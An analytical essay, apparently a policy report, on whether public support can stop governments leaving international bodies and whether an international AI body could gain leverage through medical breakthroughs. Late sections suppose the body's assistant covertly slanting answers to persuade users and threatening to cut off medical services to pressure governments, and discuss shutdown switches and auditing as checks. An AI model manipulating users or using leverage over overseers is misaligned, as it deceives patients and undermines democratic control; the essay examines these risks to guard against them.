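Leaving a body can itself turn a leader's supporters against it. *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (Good Authority, 2026) describes an experiment by Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate on the Paris Agreement on climate change, which Trump also left. In early January 2025, they told some Americans that experts expected the country to leave, and told others that it would probably stay or that the outcome was uncertain. People who expected an exit supported the agreement less, particularly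 if they were Republicans. When the researchers questioned some of the same people again after Trump announced the exit, Republican support had fallen by 9.3 points.

That fall could partly reflect other news in those weeks, but it is consistent with the result of the experiment, which randomly assigned what people read. This is a serious problem for a body that hopes public support will restrain a government, because the voters whose opinion matters most to the government are also the most likely to adopt its view.

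Leaders may even gain votes by promising to leave an international body. *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) reports survey experiments in the United States in which a candidate's position on leaving, and the way it was presented, affected whether people would vote for them. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that announcing an exit can rally support at home, although much of the public values staying in even imperfect organisations.

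Many Americans were not paying much attention to the cuts to foreign aid. In April 2026, more than a year after the cuts began, 36 per cent said they did not know enough to say whether the administration had made any, according to KFF's *Public Views on Foreign Aid and Global Health Spending* (2026). Only 45 per cent wanted the United States to play a leading or major role in improving health in developing countries, the lowest share since KFF first asked in 2016. Among Democrats, the share had fallen by 11 points in a year, so the administration's opponents had not responded to the cuts with greater support for such a role.

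### How a majority can lose

A government that wants to stay in office has to think about which voters it would lose, and these may be a small part of the public. Some invented numbers show how this works. Take YouGov's result, with 50 per cent of voters against leaving and 29 per cent in favour. Suppose that 20 per cent of the opponents voted for the government, and 80 per cent of the people in favour did. Suppose also that 2 per cent of the government's voters on either side would switch to another party if the decision disappointed them. The cost of each choice, in percentage points of the whole electorate, is:

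- **Leaving:** 50 × 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.20 points
- **Staying:** 29 × 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.46 points

The government would lose more than twice as many votes by staying in the international body as by leaving it, even though far more people want to stay. Most of those who want to stay already vote for someone else, so the government can't lose their votes by leaving.

The assumption that most people who favour leaving voted for the governing party is realistic. If there were equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, Pew's figures would mean that about 88 per cent of the partisans who supported leaving the WHO were Republicans.

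The result changes if the opponents care more than the supporters do:

| Opponents of leaving who switch | Supporters of leaving who switch | Cost of leaving | Cost of staying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.20 | 0.46 | Leave |
| 4% | 2% | 0.40 | 0.46 | Leave |
| 5% | 2% | 0.50 | 0.46 | Stay |
| 10% | 2% | 1.00 | 0.46 | Stay |
| 10% | 10% | 1.00 | 2.32 | Leave |

In this example, staying loses the government fewer votes than leaving once opponents of leaving who voted for it are about 2.3 times as likely to switch as its other voters. A body whose treatment had saved people's children might inspire such loyalty. But intense feeling helps the body only if it is stronger among those who want to stay. If the dispute also enrages people who want to leave, as in the last row, the government has even more reason to leave.

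An international body can gain as much by winning over different voters as by winning more intense support. If half of the opponents were government voters instead of a fifth, the government would lose 0.50 points by leaving, even with only 2 per cent switching. This is why Carpenter's point about varied supporters matters. A modest following among a government's own voters gives the body more influence over that government than strong support among people who would never vote for it.

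The calculation leaves out voters the government might gain by staying. Forty per cent of the electorate opposes leaving and votes for other parties. Staying would become the better choice if the government won over even a small share of them by doing so, and fewer than one in a hundred would be enough. Even that few probably would not switch, because the parties they already support also want to stay, and governments seldom win much gratitude for keeping things as they are. Anger at leaving could also make some of these voters more likely to vote, which would hurt the government more at the polls if it left.

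These electoral penalties are all small. Losing half a point might cost a government a close election, but most of the time it can ignore a loss of that size and do what it wants. In November 2026 Trump's party lost control of Congress in what Geneva Health Files' *The Historic 2026 U.S. Midterms* (2026) calls a "sweeping rebuke". Voters had many reasons to punish the Republicans, and we cannot tell from the result whether leaving the WHO was one of them. The new Congress, which takes office in January 2027, could vote to pay the unpaid dues, but Trump could veto that, and Congress cannot itself send the country's delegates to the World Health Assembly.

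### Has the United States really left?

The WHO's other members have not accepted that the United States has left. The WHO constitution has no provision for leaving, but when the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided it first met its financial obligations for the current year. It gave notice but has not paid.

The WHO (2026) said on 24 January 2026 that the American notice of withdrawal raised issues for its governing bodies to consider. The governments on its Executive Board showed little urgency about considering them. AFP's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026) reports that only Israel commented when the subject came up in February.

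In May the Assembly's members dealt with the matter indirectly by agreeing to suspend the United States' voting rights from May 2027 if it still owed about $280 million, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. Only a member has voting rights to lose, so they were treating the United States as a member. Gian Luca Burci, formerly the WHO's chief lawyer, drew the same conclusion.

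There is a precedent in the WHO's refusal to let seven Soviet-bloc countries leave in 1949 and 1950. It listed them as inactive members, and they came back a few years later without reapplying, after paying a fraction of what they owed.

The members responded similarly to Argentina, whose president, Javier Milei, had followed Trump's example. Argentine health campaigners opposed leaving the WHO, according to the People's Health Movement's *Argentina at the WHA79*. Paraguay wanted the Assembly to recognise the withdrawal. The Assembly took note of Argentina's letter and decided that no further action was desirable for now, according to the WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*.

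The legal position could make it easier for a later American president to return, but it has not brought back the money or the people. The United States did not attend the Assembly in May 2026, its first absence, according to EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*. An organisation can keep listing a country as a member without being able to make its government do anything.

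KFF reports that some American states disagree with the US exit from the WHO and are pursuing direct partnerships with it. Unlike individual citizens, states have health departments and laboratories, so they can supply useful information about outbreaks, but they cannot take the country's seat in the World Health Assembly.

### When the public won

Voters can overrule a government on membership of an international body. In the referendum of June 2016, the British government campaigned to stay in the EU, and most members of parliament also wanted to stay. On a turnout of 72 per cent, 52 per cent voted to leave. The result was not legally binding, but in February 2017 the House of Commons voted by 498 to 114 to let the government begin the exit. Britain left in January 2020.

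Among Americans who gave YouGov an opinion, 63 per cent opposed leaving the WHO, yet the United States left. The majority in Britain was smaller, but it came from an official vote on this one question, which the main parties had promised to respect. Politicians could hardly claim afterwards that the public did not care, or that it had voted about something else.

Brexit is only partly encouraging for a popular international body, because the public used its power to leave one. The prime minister, David Cameron, promised the referendum under pressure from Conservatives who disliked the EU and from a rival party that wanted to leave, and he expected to win it. A government that wanted to leave a popular body would be unlikely to risk a referendum. De Vries, Hobolt and Walter (2021), in *Politicizing International Cooperation*, argue that public involvement can stabilise international cooperation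 as well as disrupt it, depending partly on which politicians mobilise people and what opportunities they have to do so.

In Latvia, public pressure helped to delay an exit. On 30 October 2025 its parliament, the Saeima, voted to leave the Istanbul Convention, a treaty on preventing violence against women that Latvia had ratified two years before. About 5,000 people had protested outside parliament the previous day, according to International IDEA's *Large-scale mobilisation delays plans to withdraw from Istanbul Convention* (2025), and others were collecting signatures. President Edgars Rinkēvičs declined to sign the law and sent it back to parliament.

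Civic Space Watch reports that another protest in Riga, the capital, then drew 10,000 people, the same share of the population as about 1.8 million people in the United States. On 5 November the Saeima returned the law to a committee and gave members until 1 November 2026 to propose changes (Saeima, *Draft law on Latvia’s withdrawal from the Istanbul Convention*, 2025). This left the decision to the parliament that Latvians would elect in October 2026.

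The protesters had powerful allies. The prime minister, Evika Siliņa, opposed the exit and welcomed the delay, according to Eunews (2025). Opposition parties had proposed the law, and it passed because one of the governing parties supported it. *Latvia's governing coalition is falling apart* (Chmielewski, 2025) attributes the delay to pressure from both public opinion and the president. The protests might have achieved much less if the president and the prime minister had both wanted to leave. The case also concerns a treaty with only a small monitoring body and no large budget.

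A broad coalition has also stopped a funding cut, though to an American programme. In June 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to cancel $400 million for PEPFAR, which fights HIV. Several Republican senators objected, and in July the Senate took the cut out of the bill. PEPFAR had long had the support of evangelical Christians as well as liberal aid groups, so some of its defenders were people Republicans did not want to upset. The same bill cancelled about $8 billion of other foreign aid, including contributions to the UN.

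Public support for an international body may have its greatest effect by deterring governments from steps such as leaving it. Poland's Law and Justice party fought the European Commission over the independence of judges for most of its eight years in government, but it never proposed leaving the EU, and the great majority of Poles wanted to stay. The Commission withheld large sums of EU money during the dispute. Donald Tusk, an opposition leader, promised to get the money released, and he and his allies won a majority in October 2023. Abortion and the cost of living were also major issues, so the victory was not simply a vote for the Commission.

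Cases like this make public support look weaker than it is, because we notice the governments that leave a popular body but rarely hear about those that considered leaving and decided it was too dangerous. Public support seems to discourage governments quite effectively from leaving a body as popular and as important to daily life as the EU is in Poland. It has done much less to protect bodies that most voters seldom think about.

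### Governments that do not face competitive elections

The vote calculation does not apply in a state without competitive elections. The government may hold elections, but it can jail its rivals, control the news or decide the result. Nicaragua's government arrested the leading opposition candidates before the 2021 election. When it announced in 2025 that it was leaving the UN Human Rights Council, no rival party was free to campaign against the decision.

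Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) that every leader, even a dictator, depends on a group whose backing keeps them in power. This group includes a large share of the voters in a democracy, but in a dictatorship it may consist of a few hundred generals, party officials and businesspeople. An international body that has cured a million poor farmers might therefore have less influence over a dictator than one that the army's commanders want to keep.

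The wider public can still frighten a dictator by threatening unrest. In late November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against the strict controls on COVID-19, and less than two weeks later the government dropped most of them. The protests were probably not the only reason, since the virus was already spreading quickly and the controls were damaging the economy. The protesters were also opposing rules that kept people shut in their homes, and it is hard to imagine as many people risking arrest to defend an international organisation.

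Dictators can also prevent support from turning into action. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors tolerated much online criticism but deleted posts that might lead to collective action. People in such a country could perhaps praise an international body but not organise a march for it. Polls are also a poor measure of their support, because people may be afraid to tell a stranger that they disagree with the government.

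In May 2008, a cyclone left about 138,000 people dead or missing in Myanmar. The ruling generals kept most foreign relief workers out of the worst-hit area for weeks. They also went ahead with a referendum on a new constitution, which they said more than 92 per cent of voters had approved. The survivors had every reason to want the UN's help, but they had no safe way to demand it. Three weeks after the storm, the generals agreed to admit the relief workers when UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon visited and neighbouring governments had offered to coordinate the aid.

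## Could an AI body win publics over with medical breakthroughs?

No AI body exists, so nobody can measure how people feel about one or what a government would do to keep its help. There is good evidence on what AI can now do in medicine, how people regard the companies that make vaccines and AI, and how they want AI regulated. Any prediction about an AI body is an inference from that evidence and from the experience of organisations such as the WHO. A body that offered far better medicine than those organisations might fare differently.

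### A plan in which only governments vote

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains one of the most detailed plans for an international AI body, including a draft treaty. Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI, describes the plan as a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The project would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the organisation governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites.

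Nine countries would found the project. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to making advanced chips. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to cooperative countries, and later investors could buy the rest. Companies and individuals could own shares, but without voting rights.

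With 52 per cent, the United States could win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The second condition matters because the United States could meet the first alone if companies bought all of the 23 per cent on offer. It would then hold at least 52 of every 77 voting shares, which is just over two-thirds.

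Citizens have no vote in this plan, and its benefits are meant to win over governments. A country outside the project would be "in good standing" if it agreed not to train the most advanced models. It would then get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of the profits, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought admits that the founding group would be unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks nothing fairer may be feasible.

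A companion note, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), argues that the first AGI project might turn into a de facto world government. The project's board would decide its AI systems' goals. If those systems improved very quickly, the project might automate almost the whole economy, build an army or disarm its rivals before anyone could stop it. Forethought calls this speculative. It would happen only if people could control the AI, and if progress was very fast, lasted long enough and stayed inside the project. Other countries could also threaten war, or refuse to supply chip-making equipment, to get a share of the technology.

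In that future, governments would defer to the project because they could not resist it, whatever their citizens thought. Public support for an AI body matters in a less extreme future, where AI can produce important medicines but governments can still say no.

### What AI can already do in medicine

AI already diagnoses difficult cases very well, at least in simulations. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system that asks for patient information, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results come in. *Science* published a study of it in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians got 36 per cent right with textbooks and online references, and 22 per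 cent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

The physicians worked alone, but hospitals often send such hard cases to a team of specialists. The study also could not show whether patients would live longer, because it involved no real patients. Microsoft plans to test the system at a Boston hospital, where researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

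AI can also help to design medicines. Many modern drugs are proteins that work by attaching to a particular molecule in the body. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory evidence that proteins based on designs by its general-purpose models attached to all five chosen targets. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), 35 of the 322 designs tested (10.9 per cent) attached to their target. Specialised biology models supplied the sequences of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) and selected the candidates to test. The original paper on RFdiffusion, one such model, reported a success rate of 19 per cent.

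In a second experiment, OpenAI's models redesigned parts of existing antibodies, the proteins that the immune system uses to recognise invaders. Of 272 redesigned fragments based on five antibody drugs, 179 still attached to their targets. This is useful because researchers often want to change a drug without losing what makes it work. But a protein that attaches to its target in a laboratory may be useless or dangerous in a patient.

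### A new drug for bowel cancer

Suppose an AI body goes much further and designs a drug that halves deaths from bowel cancer, which kills about 900,000 people a year worldwide, including roughly 50,000 in the United States. Suppose also that the body has the right to inspect its members' data centres, and that an American president refuses to admit its inspectors. The drug would change the president's mind only if all five links in the chain held.

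The drug would first have to work in people. In the decade to 2020, only about one in twenty cancer drugs that entered human trials won American approval. AI may improve those odds by choosing better candidates, and it can speed up the paperwork. But researchers who want to know whether a drug keeps people alive for five years still have to wait five years or rely on earlier signs such as shrinking tumours.

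National and EU authorities would also control the approval and funding of any new drug. The Food and Drug Administration decides whether a drug can be sold in the United States, and the European Commission decides for the EU on the advice of its medicines agency. In England, a separate agency then decides whether the health service should pay for it. A government in a dispute with the body could hold up the drug, although blocking a cancer treatment would be much harder to defend to voters than turning away inspectors.

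An AI body might get little public credit for the drug. An American patient would hear about it from a cancer specialist, receive it at a local hospital and see a company's name on the packet. Most people call one of the COVID-19 vaccines "Moderna", after the company that sells it, although scientists at the US National Institutes of Health helped to invent it and the American government paid for much of its development. The body might also have to share credit for the AI. Under Forethought's plan, the project would contract AI development to a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, whose name many patients would already know.

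The drug would save about 25,000 Americans a year. If each of them has ten deeply grateful relatives and friends, there would be about a million such people after a four-year presidential term, or around 0.4 per cent of the country's adults. Many more people would hear about the drug and might fear cancer less, but they would have less reason to care who invented it. They might also see no connection between a good cancer drug and a right to inspect data centres.

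Public gratitude for a medical breakthrough may not last. Patients who recover from bowel cancer will probably remember the drug all their lives, but younger people may never know what the disease used to be like. Insulin saved people with type 1 diabetes from an early death, yet probably few people today feel much gratitude to the University of Toronto, whose researchers first treated a patient with it in 1922. Once a treatment is ordinary, people are more likely to notice its price and side effects.

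**Deference.** The president could praise the drug and still keep the inspectors out. Refusing an inspection would not take the drug away from anyone, so grateful voters would not have to choose between having the drug and keeping inspectors out. Suppose that half of the million grateful Americans had voted for the president's party, and that one in ten of those switched parties because of the refusal. The party would lose about 0.02 per cent of the electorate, far less than the government lost from either choice in the earlier vote calculation.

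A single drug therefore looks very unlikely to be enough to win publics over, even if it is one of the best cancer treatments in history. The link between benefit and support has the most evidence, because companies have already produced medical breakthroughs and sought public approval for themselves.

### How people treated companies that saved lives

COVID-19 vaccines are the closest recent equivalent to the medical breakthrough an AI body might hope for. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that the vaccines prevented more than 14 million deaths in their first year. Almost everyone knew about them, and many people could name the company that made theirs.

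American polls differ on how much the drug industry's reputation improved during the Covid pandemic. The Harris Poll found that the share of Americans with a positive view of the industry rose from 32 per cent in January 2020 to 62 per cent in February 2021, soon after the first vaccines arrived. Gallup, which polls each August, found a smaller rise, from 27 per cent in 2019 to 34 per cent in 2020, when companies were still testing their vaccines. By 2023 Gallup's figure had fallen to 18 per cent, the lowest it had recorded for the industry.

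The two companies asked different questions, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Many things besides the vaccines affected opinion, including the price of other drugs and a bitter political argument over compulsory vaccination. But the vaccines did not make the industry popular for long. By 2023 its reputation was worse than before the pandemic, even though its products had saved far more lives than the bowel cancer drug would save in its first few years.

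High prices can turn gratitude for a medical breakthrough into anger. In December 2013 the American company Gilead began selling Sovaldi, a pill that cured most hepatitis C patients who took it with other medicines. A twelve-week course cost $84,000. Within eight months, two senators had opened an investigation into the price, and some state health programmes were giving the pill only to the sickest patients.

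An AI body could avoid this problem. It would not need to make a profit, so it could sell its drug cheaply or license it to any manufacturer. This might win it a better reputation than drug companies have. But if dozens of companies made the drug under their own names, patients would be less likely to know that the AI body had invented it.

### Why an AI body might do better

Supporters of an AI body can reasonably object that one cancer drug is too modest an example, since an advanced AI system might produce a series of new treatments for heart disease, dementia and many kinds of infection. About 3 million Americans die each year. If the body's treatments prevented a tenth of those deaths, and each person saved had ten grateful relatives and friends, then after four years about 12 million people would have a strong personal reason to value the body. That is more than 4 per cent of American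 adults, and they would probably come from every region and both parties. The successful agencies Carpenter studied also had supporters in many groups.

Repeated benefits could also sustain gratitude. People who took the cancer drug for granted might notice a treatment for their parents' dementia, and then one for their own arthritis. The research on PEPFAR suggests that aid improves a provider's image when it is sustained and visible. But if new treatments arrived every year, people might come to expect them and see a year without one as a failure.

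AI could also bring the body into direct contact with people. More than a billion people use AI systems, often through an app with a company's name on it. If the body ran a medical assistant, a user who asked it about a worrying mole would know that the body ran it. The body would be reaching that user without going through the ministry, the clinic or the drug company, which tend to take the credit for other kinds of medical help.

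An assistant would also expose the body to blame. If one as accurate as MAI-DxO assessed a million very hard cases, it would be wrong in about 170,000 of them. Physicians working alone with references would be wrong in about 640,000, at the rate in Microsoft's study, but that would be little comfort to a patient whom the assistant had misdiagnosed. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes how a Dutch algorithm pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty by wrongly requiring them to repay child benefits. The government eventually had to resign. An AI body that made a similar mistake might face the same anger in many countries at once.

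Governments could also block access to the assistant. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks. Some people would get around a ban, but most people who are ill and elderly probably would not.

### More users, but little more trust

AI companies already deal directly with the public, as an AI body would want to, but this does not seem to have made them better liked. The public relations firm Edelman found that trust in AI companies fell from 61 per cent in 2019 to 53 per cent in 2024 across the countries it surveyed, and from 50 to 35 per cent in the United States. ChatGPT, which made AI chatbots popular, came out towards the end of that period.

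Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans show a similar pattern. The share of adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18 per cent in 2023 to 34 per cent in 2025. In both years, about half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. People who use AI may still trust it more than people who don't, and the average may hide gains among users. People might also have grown more worried without the chance to try it. But there is no sign that a useful product by itself wins public support for the organisations behind it.

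The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) that people care whether an organisation has the right to make decisions about them, as well as whether it makes them well. Social media let far more people publish their views and find an audience, but many users came to resent a few companies' power to decide what others could see. Abiri concludes that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy.

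Abiri's main example, social media companies, is an imperfect comparison for an AI body. These companies also spread falsehoods and collected personal data, so some of the anger at them was about poor results. Private companies may also seem to have less right to make rules than a body that elected governments set up. But who gave the body its power would become a more pressing question once it defied one of those governments, and curing diseases would not settle it.

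### What do people want from the governance of AI?

The best international evidence on this comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, who tested what kind of AI regulation people prefer. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents chose between proposals whose features varied at random (a conjoint experiment).

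Each participant compared nine pairs of proposals, which concerned AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied in three ways:

- **Objective:** to strengthen people's safety against AI harms, or to strengthen innovation in AI.
- **Who writes the rules:** government authorities or technology firms.
- **Level:** national or international.

Because the features varied independently, Lundgren and Tallberg could work out how much each one mattered. They compared how often people chose proposals with a feature and how often they chose proposals with its alternative, whatever the other features were.

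People chose about 56 per cent of the proposals that put safety first and about 44 per cent of those that put innovation first, a gap of 12 percentage points. The preferences for government over industry regulation and for international over national regulation were much weaker, at about 3 points each.

The international preference also did not hold everywhere:

| Country | National or international regulation? |
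|---|---|
| Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain | International |
| United States | No clear preference |
| China | National |

An AI body would most need the consent of the United States and China, which lead the world in AI, but people there were the least enthusiastic about international regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg point out that people's views of international cooperation on trade and the environment also tend to reflect their country's competitive position.

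The preference for safety may be a problem for an AI body that hopes to win support through medicine, because it would be promoting itself as a source of innovation. People might prefer a body that they saw as keeping dangerous AI under control. Those who thought AI was risky preferred safety especially strongly, so a serious accident might do more for a safety body's popularity than cures would. But the proposals described innovation only in general terms, and none concerned medicine. Someone who chose safety over "technological innovation in AI" might choose differently if the innovation were a cure for their own illness.

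The experiment also tested opinions about regulating AI, but not about whether an international body should develop it. A person can want international rules for nuclear power without wanting the UN to build reactors. The experiment also didn't put the international level in conflict with the participant's own government. The most popular combination had government authorities writing rules that apply internationally, which sounds more like states working together than like a body that can overrule them.

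Across the seven countries, support for regulating AI averaged 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. An AI body would therefore start with a public that wants AI regulated, but it would still have to persuade people that it was the right organisation to do it.

### If people could not trust their own gratitude

An AI body could try to win support by using its AI to persuade people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works by having almost 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models. A conversation changed people's opinions considerably more than a written message from the same kind of model, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended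 to make them less accurate.

The participants had agreed to take part in a study and discuss politics for several minutes, which most people would not ordinarily do. A medical assistant's users, by contrast, would already be talking to it, perhaps every day and about things they had told nobody else. It might mention that the government was threatening the service, and choose its words to suit a frightened patient or an angry one. The Commission's 2023 advertisements sorted people into crude groups by their interests, but an assistant could adapt its argument to each person.

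People might see through this, as they often discount an organisation's praise of itself. They would find it harder to see through if the assistant never praised the body openly, and only gave answers slightly more favourable to it when users asked about its critics.

Persuasion of this kind would also make polls about the body worthless. In both the political claim and the moral claim, public support is a sign that people have judged the body for themselves. If the body had shaped their judgement in private conversations, 80 per cent approval would be evidence of its skill at persuasion, and a government would have good reason to ignore the polls.

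### Medicine as leverage

The body could also threaten to withdraw its help, especially if that help were an AI service running on computers it controls. If a country's hospitals had relied on the service's diagnoses for ten years and trained fewer specialists as a result, switching it off could do great harm. A pill would be harder to withhold, because other manufacturers can usually work out how to copy it, and WTO rules let governments license them to do so without the inventor's permission in some circumstances.

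Such a threat would make the last link in the chain much stronger. In the bowel cancer example, voters could keep the drug whatever happened to the inspectors. If the body said it would withdraw its services unless the inspectors were let in, millions of patients would have an urgent reason to demand that the president give way. But they would be acting out of fear of losing those services, which would not give the body any right to their support.

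Forethought's plan contains a version of this threat, though it is aimed at governments. The draft treaty lets countries in good standing trade for new AI-developed products and cuts other countries out of AI-related trade. Taken literally, these terms would cover AI-designed medicines, so citizens could lose access to a cancer treatment because their government secretly trained a forbidden model.

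There is a serious argument for some penalty of this kind, because a country that trains a dangerous model might put everyone else at risk, and losing trade is a much milder punishment than a military attack on its data centres. Forethought also wants outsiders to receive large benefits so that they have less reason to steal the technology or take desperate measures to stop the project. But the plan could keep most of its deterrent effect if it exempted medicine, as international sanctions usually do. Governments that want to compete in AI probably care more about chips and software than about cancer drugs, and patients have no control over what their governments train.

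### Could rules prevent this?

**Limits on campaigning.** Governments could forbid the body from promoting itself through its medical services or targeting people based on their health records or political views. Congress set a precedent in 1908, when it responded to Gifford Pinchot's publicity by barring the Forest Service from paying for newspaper and magazine articles. A total ban on communication would go too far, because patients need to know what a drug does and citizens need to know what the body is doing. A better rule might let the body publish anything, as long as everyone could see it, but prohibit its assistants from arguing for its interests in private. Outside auditors could check compliance by asking the assistants thousands of questions about the body and its critics.

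The body could share credit for each treatment with the health ministries, hospitals and companies that helped deliver it. This would be more honest, since they would have done much of the work. It would also give governments a reason to keep cooperating, because they could present the treatment to voters as partly their own success. The body would then have less public support of its own to use against governments, which would help keep its power in check but make it harder for it to stand up to a bad government.

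**Independent review.** National regulators should continue to decide whether the body's medicines are safe, even though this delays the medicines. People harmed by its AI would also need somewhere to complain. Abiri recommends impartial review of important decisions, with published deadlines and the power to correct both the decision and the rule behind it. Meta has a board of outside experts that reviews some of its decisions about what users may post. Abiri thinks such a board can make a company's use of its power fairer but cannot justify the company having that power. The same would be true of a review panel for an AI body that had lost its members' consent.

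Forethought proposes a temporary treaty, with permanent arrangements to follow within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat also began with an interim agreement, which its founders signed in 1964 and replaced with a permanent one in 1973. The case for waiting is that nobody yet knows how to govern such powerful technology, and people may understand it better once it exists.

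A deadline would be of little use if the body had become powerful enough to ignore it. Forethought would therefore give the leaders of every founding country a switch that could shut down the project's data centres, and would divide the encrypted models among the founders so that no single country could take them for itself. These measures protect the founders from one another, but they would not protect anyone else if all nine founders wanted to stay in power. The draft treaty also sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

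The mandate could instead expire at fixed intervals, as CICIG's did, unless each member's parliament voted to renew it. Voters would have regular chances to get rid of the body, and grateful ones could press their representatives to keep it. Hospitals would need their own copies of any AI they relied on, so that a parliament could vote no without cutting off patients mid-treatment.
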